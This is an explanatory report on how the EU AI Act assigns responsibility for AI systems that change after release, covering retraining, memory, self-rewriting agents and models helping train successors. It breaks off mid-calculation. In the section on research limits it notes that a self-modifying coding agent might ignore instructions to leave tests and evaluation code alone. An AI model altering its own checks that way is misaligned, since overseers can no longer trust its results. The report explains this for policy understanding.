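# The EU AI Act and responsibility for advanced and self-modifying AI systems

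## What is the EU AI Act, and whom does it make responsible?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council (the body in which member states' governments vote on laws) adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first amendments to the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed several definitions.

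Under Article 1, the Act aims for a single European market in which people take up AI and for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses hiring to explain why older laws were not enough. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was treated unfairly.

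The EU AI Act regulates high-risk AI using the method of product-safety law, the body of rules behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices. Legislators set requirements. Before the first sale, the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, sometimes with the help of an outside body, and puts the mark on it. Regulators then monitor the market and can order dangerous products off it. The Act calls the check before release *conformity assessment* and the regulators *market surveillance authorities*. This method suits software less well than toys, because companies update their software and some AI systems keep learning from the data they meet in use. The system in use may therefore differ from the one that was checked.

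### Provider and deployer

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each candidate and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The tool uses a language model trained by a larger AI developer, which the company pays for access. A supermarket chain buys the tool to fill jobs in its shops. All three organisations contribute to every rejection, and each has a different legal position.

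The software company is the *provider* of the tool. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A company that bought the whole program from a contractor and sold it under its own brand would still be the provider.

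The supermarket chain is the *deployer*, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. Personal, non-professional use does not count, so an applicant who uses a chatbot to edit their own CV is not a deployer. A chain that built its own screening tool and used it on its applicants would be both provider and deployer, because the Act treats a maker's first use of its own system as a form of release, called "putting into service".

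Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems. Deployers have fewer, which concern how they use the systems. Importers, distributors and manufacturers who build AI into their products also have duties. Only people or organisations can hold these roles, so when an AI system changes itself, a person or company must still be legally responsible for the result.

The Act can apply to companies outside the EU. It covers a provider in California that sells the hiring tool in the EU. It also covers a recruitment agency in New York that runs the tool there and sends the ranking to an office in Paris, because the Act applies where people use a system's output in the EU. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it mostly exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the transparency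 duties.

### The system and the model inside it

The third organisation, which developed the language model, is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, not of the hiring tool. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu); they need further components, such as a user interface. The software company supplied those components and gave the result a purpose, which makes it a *downstream provider*, the Act's term for a provider that integrates a model into a system. If the model developer also sells a chat assistant based on the same model, it is the provider of that assistant too, but still not of the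 hiring tool.

An AI system, in Article 3, is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition adds that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Those five words are the closest it comes to systems that change themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning, through which a system's behaviour changes while in use, so that the same input may later give a different result. The guidelines put the weight on the word "may". A frozen system and one that learns every day are both AI systems, and the ability to learn makes no difference to whether the Act applies. (The guidelines do not bind anyone; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret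 the Act with authority.)

The Act has no separate legal category for self-modifying systems, which alter their own parameters, memory, code or tools, or help to train their successors. It also has none for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a published answer on agents, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of system and model already cover them. The closest thing to a category is a list of codes, in an annex added by the Digital Omnibus, for the kinds of AI that an outside assessor may be qualified to check. One code covers systems "that learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". These codes determine which assessors can check a system, but they place no extra duties on whoever builds it.

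### The risk classes

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mainly on how the system is used. The Commission's overview describes four levels of risk.

At the top are nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
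- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion;
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions;
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

If the software company added a feature that judged employees' moods from webcam footage, that feature would be banned. The ninth ban, which the Digital Omnibus added, covers systems that the provider says are for producing such material. It also covers systems for which such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

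An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is based on existing product law. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside conformity assessment of that product for reasons of health or safety. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under the Digital Omnibus, a component that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also largely exempted machinery from the Act's direct application, as cars and aircraft already were. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

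The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Commission names CV-sorting software as an example, so the hiring tool belongs here. A provider can escape the class by showing that its system poses no significant risk because it does one of four modest things:

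- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only sorted incoming CVs by vacancy might qualify for the exemption. The hiring tool would not, because a system that profiles people can never qualify, and scoring candidates on their likely performance at work is profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused.

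On this second route, classification depends on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission's guidelines distinguish this purpose from a system's objectives, which are internal to it and may arise from its interaction with its surroundings. A learning system's objectives could therefore drift without that alone changing its class. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed there and after weighing eleven criteria. One criterion is how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it, but none covers whether the system keeps changing after release.

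The level below high-risk carries transparency duties. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. One system can sit on two levels of the pyramid. If the hiring tool interviewed applicants through a chatbot, it would be high-risk, and its provider would also have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to an AI. Systems on the lowest level, such as most spam filters, have no specific requirements. Their providers and deployers need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that covers every AI system and that the Digital Omnibus softened.

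The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it classifies by capability, regardless of their eventual use. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service with updates to October 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and other requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the running example, the model developer is responsible under the rules for general-purpose models, and the software company is responsible under the high-risk rules.

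### When each part applies

The rules take effect in stages, and the table gives the main dates after the Digital Omnibus. The date for older models comes from the European Commission's published answers, and the last row comes from *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

| Date | What starts to apply | Applies on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
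| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy and the first eight bans | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models; transparency duties | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban; marking of synthetic content by systems released before 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | No |
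| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools (originally 2 August 2026) | No |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | No |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those released before the rules applied | No |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large border, visa and policing databases | No |

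The model developer already has duties, and the Commission can enforce them. The software company and the supermarket chain so far have almost no duties specific to hiring.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The Act depends heavily on technical standards that others have to write. According to the European Commission, the law defines the results required and leaves the technical solutions to industry-driven standards. For instance, it requires the data used to train a hiring tool to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no method for measuring that. A provider that follows an official *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, the provider has to find its own way to prove compliance, which a regulator may not accept.

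In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. Member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The Commission itself was due to give companies guidelines on what counts as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared only on 19 May.

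After companies and member states complained, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, sees the changes as part of a growing political debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection. Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

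In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council defend the delay on grounds of cost and workability. They argue that missing standards and authorities would have made compliance much more expensive, and that this added cost would have outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. The argument is reasonable. Providers could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most.

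Much of the burden of the delay, though, falls on people outside the industry. The Commission argued for the Act on the grounds that existing law gives some protection but not enough. By that reasoning, a job applicant ranked by an AI system in 2027 goes without protection that the EU had promised for August 2026.

Raposo (2026) makes a different complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk AI. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. That is close to the truth for the hiring tool. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises clients that the underlying obligations "remain unchanged" and take considerable time to prepare for. It is less true for makers of machinery, or of products whose AI no longer counts as a safety component, because the substance of the law did change for them.

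It is also unclear whether the extra time will be enough. By late October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if those standards are unfinished. Some of the Commission's guidance is also due very late. For example, its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

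The most lasting effect of the delay probably comes from Article 111, which exempts systems released before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline is enough. If the software company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it makes no such change. The sixteen-month delay extended the exemption to hiring tools released during that time, and gave their makers a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the tools.

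## How do AI systems change after release?

A hiring tool that a supermarket chain buys in January may rank the same applicant differently in June. The software company, the supermarket, or the developer of the language model inside the tool may have changed it. Some systems also change through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to change them. Whether a change has legal consequences depends largely on what it affected and whether the provider had planned for it.

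The language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. The software company combines the model with written instructions, stored data, tools (other programs the model can run) and settings such as the score needed for the shortlist. A change to any of these can change who gets an interview.

### Retraining and online learning

In scheduled retraining, the provider gathers recent data, trains the model on it, tests the result and replaces the old version. This is common in products, and customers sometimes do it themselves. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer whose HR department periodically retrains its screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data and the tool's features stay the same, but its performance may shift slightly between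 demographic groups. Retraining can leave a good record, because a company that keeps the old parameters can run both versions on the same applications and compare the rankings.

Online learning has no such clear break between versions. Suppose the hiring tool treated every invitation to interview as a sign that it had ranked the applicant well, and adjusted its parameters a little each night. The software company would set up the process once, and every update would then depend on the recruiters' clicks. If recruiters kept passing over older applicants, the tool would start to rank them lower, although no engineer had chosen that. Unless the company saved regular copies, the version that rejected a particular applicant would no longer exist.

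Recommendation feeds and advertising systems commonly keep learning from their users after release. Large language models mostly do not, because developers freeze the parameters before release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could direct its own further training. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model a short passage. The model wrote a list of the passage's implications, and a program trained the model on that list. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers tried several lists for each passage and trained the model to write more lists like the most successful one. They called the method SEAL and each list a *self-edit*.

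The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on the passages, and only 33.5% after training on the raw text. Training on its own lists raised the score to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice at writing them. Training on lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

In another test, on abstract visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own training settings and ways of varying the examples. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% when it had not practised making these choices and 0% when it did no training on the puzzles. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model of that size could solve them. With a training set-up designed by people, the model solved all eight.

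As SEAL learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. This effect, called *catastrophic forgetting*, matters for any product that keeps learning. A hiring tool with this weakness could pass a test before release and fail the same test after a few hundred updates. Evaluation is another obstacle, because each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate and required questions with known answers, which are rarely available in ordinary use.

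People still made many of the decisions in this experiment. The model could choose only training data and training settings. The same was true in a follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), although the paper notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model.

### A new model inside the same product

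The software company may also replace the language model in its hiring tool with a newer one. Customers see the same screens and brand, but every parameter of the model is different. In Schnurr's version of this case, the swap significantly affects the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Instructions tuned for the old model may also work less well with the new one.

Such swaps are routine, and the software company does not always choose when they happen. Model developers retire old models, and some offer a model name that always points to the latest version. A company that uses such a name may find that its tool has suddenly changed. The company can use its logs to see which model produced each ranking. But it does not have the parameters of a model that it pays to access, so it cannot run the model again to investigate a complaint after the developer retires it.

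### Memory, settings and other systems

A model's behaviour can change while its parameters stay the same, because its output depends on two things:

output = *f*(parameters, input)

The input is everything the model receives, including the provider's instructions, the user's request, documents that the system has looked up and notes from earlier sessions. (Many systems also choose randomly among likely words, so two runs can differ even when nothing has changed.)

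Stored memory affects a model's output by adding to its input. Suppose the hiring tool saves a note that the manager of the Lyon shop rejected three applicants with gaps in their CVs. The next time the tool ranks candidates for Lyon, it adds this note to the model's input, and an applicant who took two years off to look after a parent may rank lower. The user may have asked for the note, or the system may have saved it automatically. Notes are easier to read than parameters, so memory can leave a clear record. But to explain a particular ranking, the company needs to know which notes the model received at the time, and the system may since have rewritten or deleted them. Memory is already common in chat assistants and AI agents.

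Changing the settings can have the same effect. In another of Schnurr's examples, the HR department uses the vendor's controls to change the weights for scoring candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews, even though the code and training data stay the same.

An update to one AI system can even change how another behaves. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives risk scores that mean something slightly different from those it was tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has altered it.

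### Agents that write their own tools and code

Coding agents sold today write small programs during a task, and many can save instructions for later tasks. A hiring agent might write a script that discards CVs it cannot read, which would change who gets considered, perhaps only for one afternoon. If the script was stored in a temporary folder, it may be deleted before anyone asks about it.

Some research systems modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a software problem. Other systems rewrite the code of the whole agent. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), researchers gave a coding agent the task of improving its own code. They tested each new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and added it to an archive. For the next round, the system picked a version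 from the archive, not necessarily the newest, and that version modified itself. The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

The researchers removed parts of the design to find out what the progress depended on. When the same unchanging agent made all the modifications, the system could not keep improving. When they removed the archive, so that each version could build only on the most recent one, the system made very little progress. The archive therefore both drives the improvement and preserves its history. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a later system, stores the source code and test results of every variant in a family tree. It also lets an agent learn from more than its latest failure, by comparing its attempts at several tasks or studying how a different agent handled the same task. A company that kept such an archive for a product could trace each change to its origin.

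These methods work best when the task resembles the work of self-modification. As *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at changing its own code, but one that gets better at writing poetry probably will not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one response, which is to combine the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in a single editable program, so that the procedure for making improvements can change too. The same survey warns that such an open-ended process is harder to keep from degenerating.

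Researchers limit what the agents may change. Under the task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent must make exactly one focused change and leave the tests and evaluation code alone. An agent might not follow these written instructions. To enforce the one about tests and evaluation code, a developer would also have to block the agent's access to those files.

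### Models that help to train their successors

AI developers use their current models to write training code, produce training data and run experiments. This work affects the next model without changing the one already released. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It says AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

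The most detailed outside study of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

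METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

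Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Readers can see roughly how METR arrived at the 1.9 figure, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

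Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger gain in researchers' productivity, perhaps tenfold. Faster research alone has a limited effect because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. The tenfold figure comes from a simple economic model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

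Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. According to a document dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

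Even people inside the company can find this kind of change hard to recognise. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to check it for security threats. Researchers could use such logs to see what each model did, but they would still have to estimate how much that work contributed to the next model.

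A single product can undergo several of these changes at once.

| Kind of change | What changes | Who or what starts it | What record remains | Where it happens today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Parameters | Provider, sometimes the customer | Dated versions, if the company keeps them | Common in products |
| Online learning from user data | Parameters, in small steps | Provider sets it up; users' behaviour drives it | Little, unless the provider saves regular copies | Common in feeds and advertising; rare in large language models |
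| Swap of the underlying model | The whole model | Provider, or the model developer by retiring or updating a model | Model name in the logs; the old model may be unavailable | Common in products |
| Stored memory | Notes added to the model's input | User, or the system automatically | Readable notes, unless the system overwrites them | Common in assistants and agents |
| Agent writes its own tools, prompts or code | Software and instructions around the model | Agent, within the access people give it | Full history in some research archives; temporary files may vanish | Small tools and saved instructions in products; rewriting of whole agents mostly in research |
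| Model helps to train its successor | Parameters of the next model | Developer, which delegates work to the model | Internal logs, mostly confidential | AI laboratories |

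## What must providers and deployers of high-risk systems do?

Before the software company can sell its high-risk hiring tool, it has to meet seven requirements, check its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the tool. After the sale, it has to monitor the tool's performance. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, most of these duties would suit a product that never changes. Several also deal with later changes, and two provisions expressly cover systems that keep learning.

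None of this binds the company until 2 December 2027. The articles on conformity assessment, registration, monitoring and incident reports formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and no rule in force classifies a hiring tool as high-risk until the later date.

### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

The company first has to work out whether the duties apply to it. Under the Article 6(3) exemption described earlier, the provider of a listed system can declare it not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and performs one of four modest tasks. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must show its written reasoning to a national authority on request.

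The Digital Omnibus shortened the EU database entry for providers that claim an exemption. The provider must still name the exempt task it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. This saves little work, because the provider still has to write the full assessment. Outsiders lose more than providers gain, because a journalist or trade union can see that a company claimed an exemption for its CV software, but not why.

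A system can also lose its exemption if its behaviour changes. For example, a program that only sorts CVs by vacancy might start saving notes about applicants and using them to predict who will do well. That is profiling, which rules out the exemption. The four exempt tasks are defined by what the provider intends the system to do, but the profiling rule depends on what the system actually does, so the exemption could end without any decision by the provider. The provider must keep its database entry up to date, but Article 6 contains no explicit duty to repeat the assessment when the system changes.

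### Risk management and data

Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove or reduce them through design where it can, and add controls for the rest. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. Otherwise, a company could see the results and then choose a threshold that its product passes.

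Risk management continues for as long as the system is in use, and the provider must take account of what it learns from monitoring. The provider of the hiring tool must therefore ask what new risks each retraining or change of model brings. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so if the hiring tool adjusts its parameters every night in response to recruiters' clicks, those clicks are training data too. The company cannot inspect them before release because recruiters have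 not made them yet. In practice it would need automatic checks that run before each update.

Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as health data to find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants. Article 4a, which was added by the Omnibus and already applies, allows the company to use such data when no other data will do, if it protects the data and deletes it afterwards. Deployers may do the same.

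### Documentation, logs and instructions

The provider must prepare technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. For a system that will change, the most important part is the description of predetermined changes. It covers the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that will keep it compliant, with dated and signed test reports. If a learning system later changes as described, the change does not count as a substantial modification and so does not require a new conformity assessment.

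The documentation must also describe relevant changes "made by the provider". A script that an agent writes for itself, such as one that discards unreadable CVs, does not obviously fit those words. The general duty to keep the documentation up to date probably covers such a script, but the Act sets no deadline for the update. A company whose tool changes every night could hardly rewrite its documentation after each change, but it could describe the update process once and have software record each new version.

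Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. For the hiring tool, useful entries would include a new model version, a change to the scoring weights, a sudden rise in rejections or a new script. Providers must draw up their own lists, because the Act sets a minimum list of events only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A provider that logs too little may not notice that its system has changed enough to need a new assessment.

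Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The period for documentation is ten years. If an applicant complains after eight months, the company may still be able to explain how it designed the tool but no longer have the record of what the tool did with their application.

Under Article 13, the provider must also give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the necessary human oversight and any predetermined changes. The supermarket chain therefore learns what kinds of change to expect, but Article 13 does not entitle it to a notice each time one happens. The instructions must be correct, however, so the provider should revise them when a change makes the stated accuracy wrong.

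### Human oversight, accuracy and security

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, resist trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. Oversight is harder when the system keeps changing. For example, a recruiter who learned in January that a hiring tool undervalues part-time work may still be correcting for that in April, even though an update in March removed the fault.

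The stop function must halt the system in a safe state. The Act does not require a way to return to an earlier version, though it mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. If the supermarket stopped a tool that rewrites parts of itself and could not undo the last change, it would have no working tool.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no minimum figure; the provider chooses the metrics and declares the results in the instructions. Consistency is hard to achieve in a system that learns. A hiring tool that gradually forgot what it had learned earlier, as the language model in the SEAL experiment did, would have trouble meeting the requirement.

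Article 15(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their providers must eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible, and deal with any that remain. In the hiring tool, such a loop could develop in four steps:

1. The tool ranks older applicants slightly too low.
2. Recruiters, who mostly read the top of the list, invite fewer of them.
3. The tool treats the missing invitations as evidence that its ranking was right.
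4. At the next update it ranks older applicants lower still.

The company could weaken the loop by adding some randomly chosen applicants to every shortlist, or by training only on decisions that recruiters made without seeing the scores.

The Act does not define "continue to learn". Nightly changes to parameters clearly qualify. Stored notes are a less clear case, because a provider could argue that a model with fixed parameters learns nothing. The broader reading seems better, since a note about rejected applicants with gaps in their CVs can produce the same feedback loop.

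Providers must also protect their systems against attacks, including data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. If a model is frozen after training, the danger of poisoning mostly ends there, but a hiring tool that keeps learning from recruiters' clicks remains exposed because anyone with a recruiter's password can influence its training.

### Quality management and the conformity assessment

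Article 17 requires a written quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures the company uses to keep its product compliant. It must include a procedure for managing modifications, a testing schedule and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. The company must therefore have made someone responsible for managing changes such as nightly updates, even if no engineer chose a particular update. Smaller companies can meet some of these requirements in a simplified way.

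Then comes the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the provider carries it out itself. It has to verify three things:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- the technical documentation shows that the system meets the requirements;
- the design process and the monitoring arrangements match the documentation.

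If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for compliance. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital, and registers the tool in a public database. The entry describes the tool's purpose, data and basic logic, but has no field for a history of changes.

In the remaining area, biometrics, the provider of a system such as face recognition can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such checks. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, which may also involve a notified body.

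A notified body that has certified a biometric system stays involved after release. The provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and about any such change the provider "otherwise becomes aware of", which could include changes the system makes to itself. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, and its certificate lasts at most four years. The provider of a hiring tool decides for itself whether a change needs a new assessment, and its own assessment has no routine audit or expiry date.

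Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue for scarce assessors, and regulators can still demand the documents later. But it is a weaker safeguard for a system that changes often, because the company has a commercial reason to decide that each change is minor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

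### Standards and outside assessors

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers, and only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. Most of the standards, including those on accuracy and logging, were still unfinished in late October 2026. If they remain late, the Commission can adopt its own *common specifications* instead.

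While the delay leaves providers without standards or common specifications, the maker of a face recognition system must have it assessed by a notified body. The maker of a hiring tool still assesses its own system, but must also choose the criteria.

Notified bodies also need the right expertise, which national authorities record using the codes in Annex XIV. One set of codes identifies the product or biometric use, and another identifies the technology. To assess a system that recognises customers' emotions and keeps learning, a body might need code AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0205 for systems that learn from their environment. The codes don't affect hiring tools, because notified bodies don't assess those tools.

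The boundaries between the codes are unclear. The code for learning systems belongs to a group that excludes generative AI and general-purpose systems, which have their own code, so it may not cover a learning system that uses a large language model. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI, but only those "not covered by other codes", and most of today's agents run on language models, which the generative AI code already covers. The Commission can amend the list, and it may need to clarify these boundaries before authorities can tell whether an assessor is qualified to check an agent.

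### Monitoring after release

Under Article 72, providers must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that they still comply. According to Recital 155, this monitoring is key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems. In the hospital example, the provider of the ward monitor should therefore watch for changes in the risk scores the monitor receives from the other system.

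The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before release. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union's legislators argue in the recitals that this gives providers more freedom to design monitoring that suits their organisation. The change also leaves each provider to decide how much data is enough, and small samples can easily miss a real decline.

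A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers.

### An invented example: how many cases reveal a fall in accuracy?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the company declares that its hiring tool is 92% accurate, meaning that its shortlisting decisions match an expert panel's in 92 of 100 cases. After release, the panel reviews a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's decisions. The company wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 90%.

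A sample of 100 applications is far too small. Even if nothing had changed, the number of correct decisions would typically vary by about three from one sample to the next, which is more than the two-case difference the company is looking for. To calculate a suitable sample size, the company must choose how often it will accept two kinds of error. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 90%. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842:

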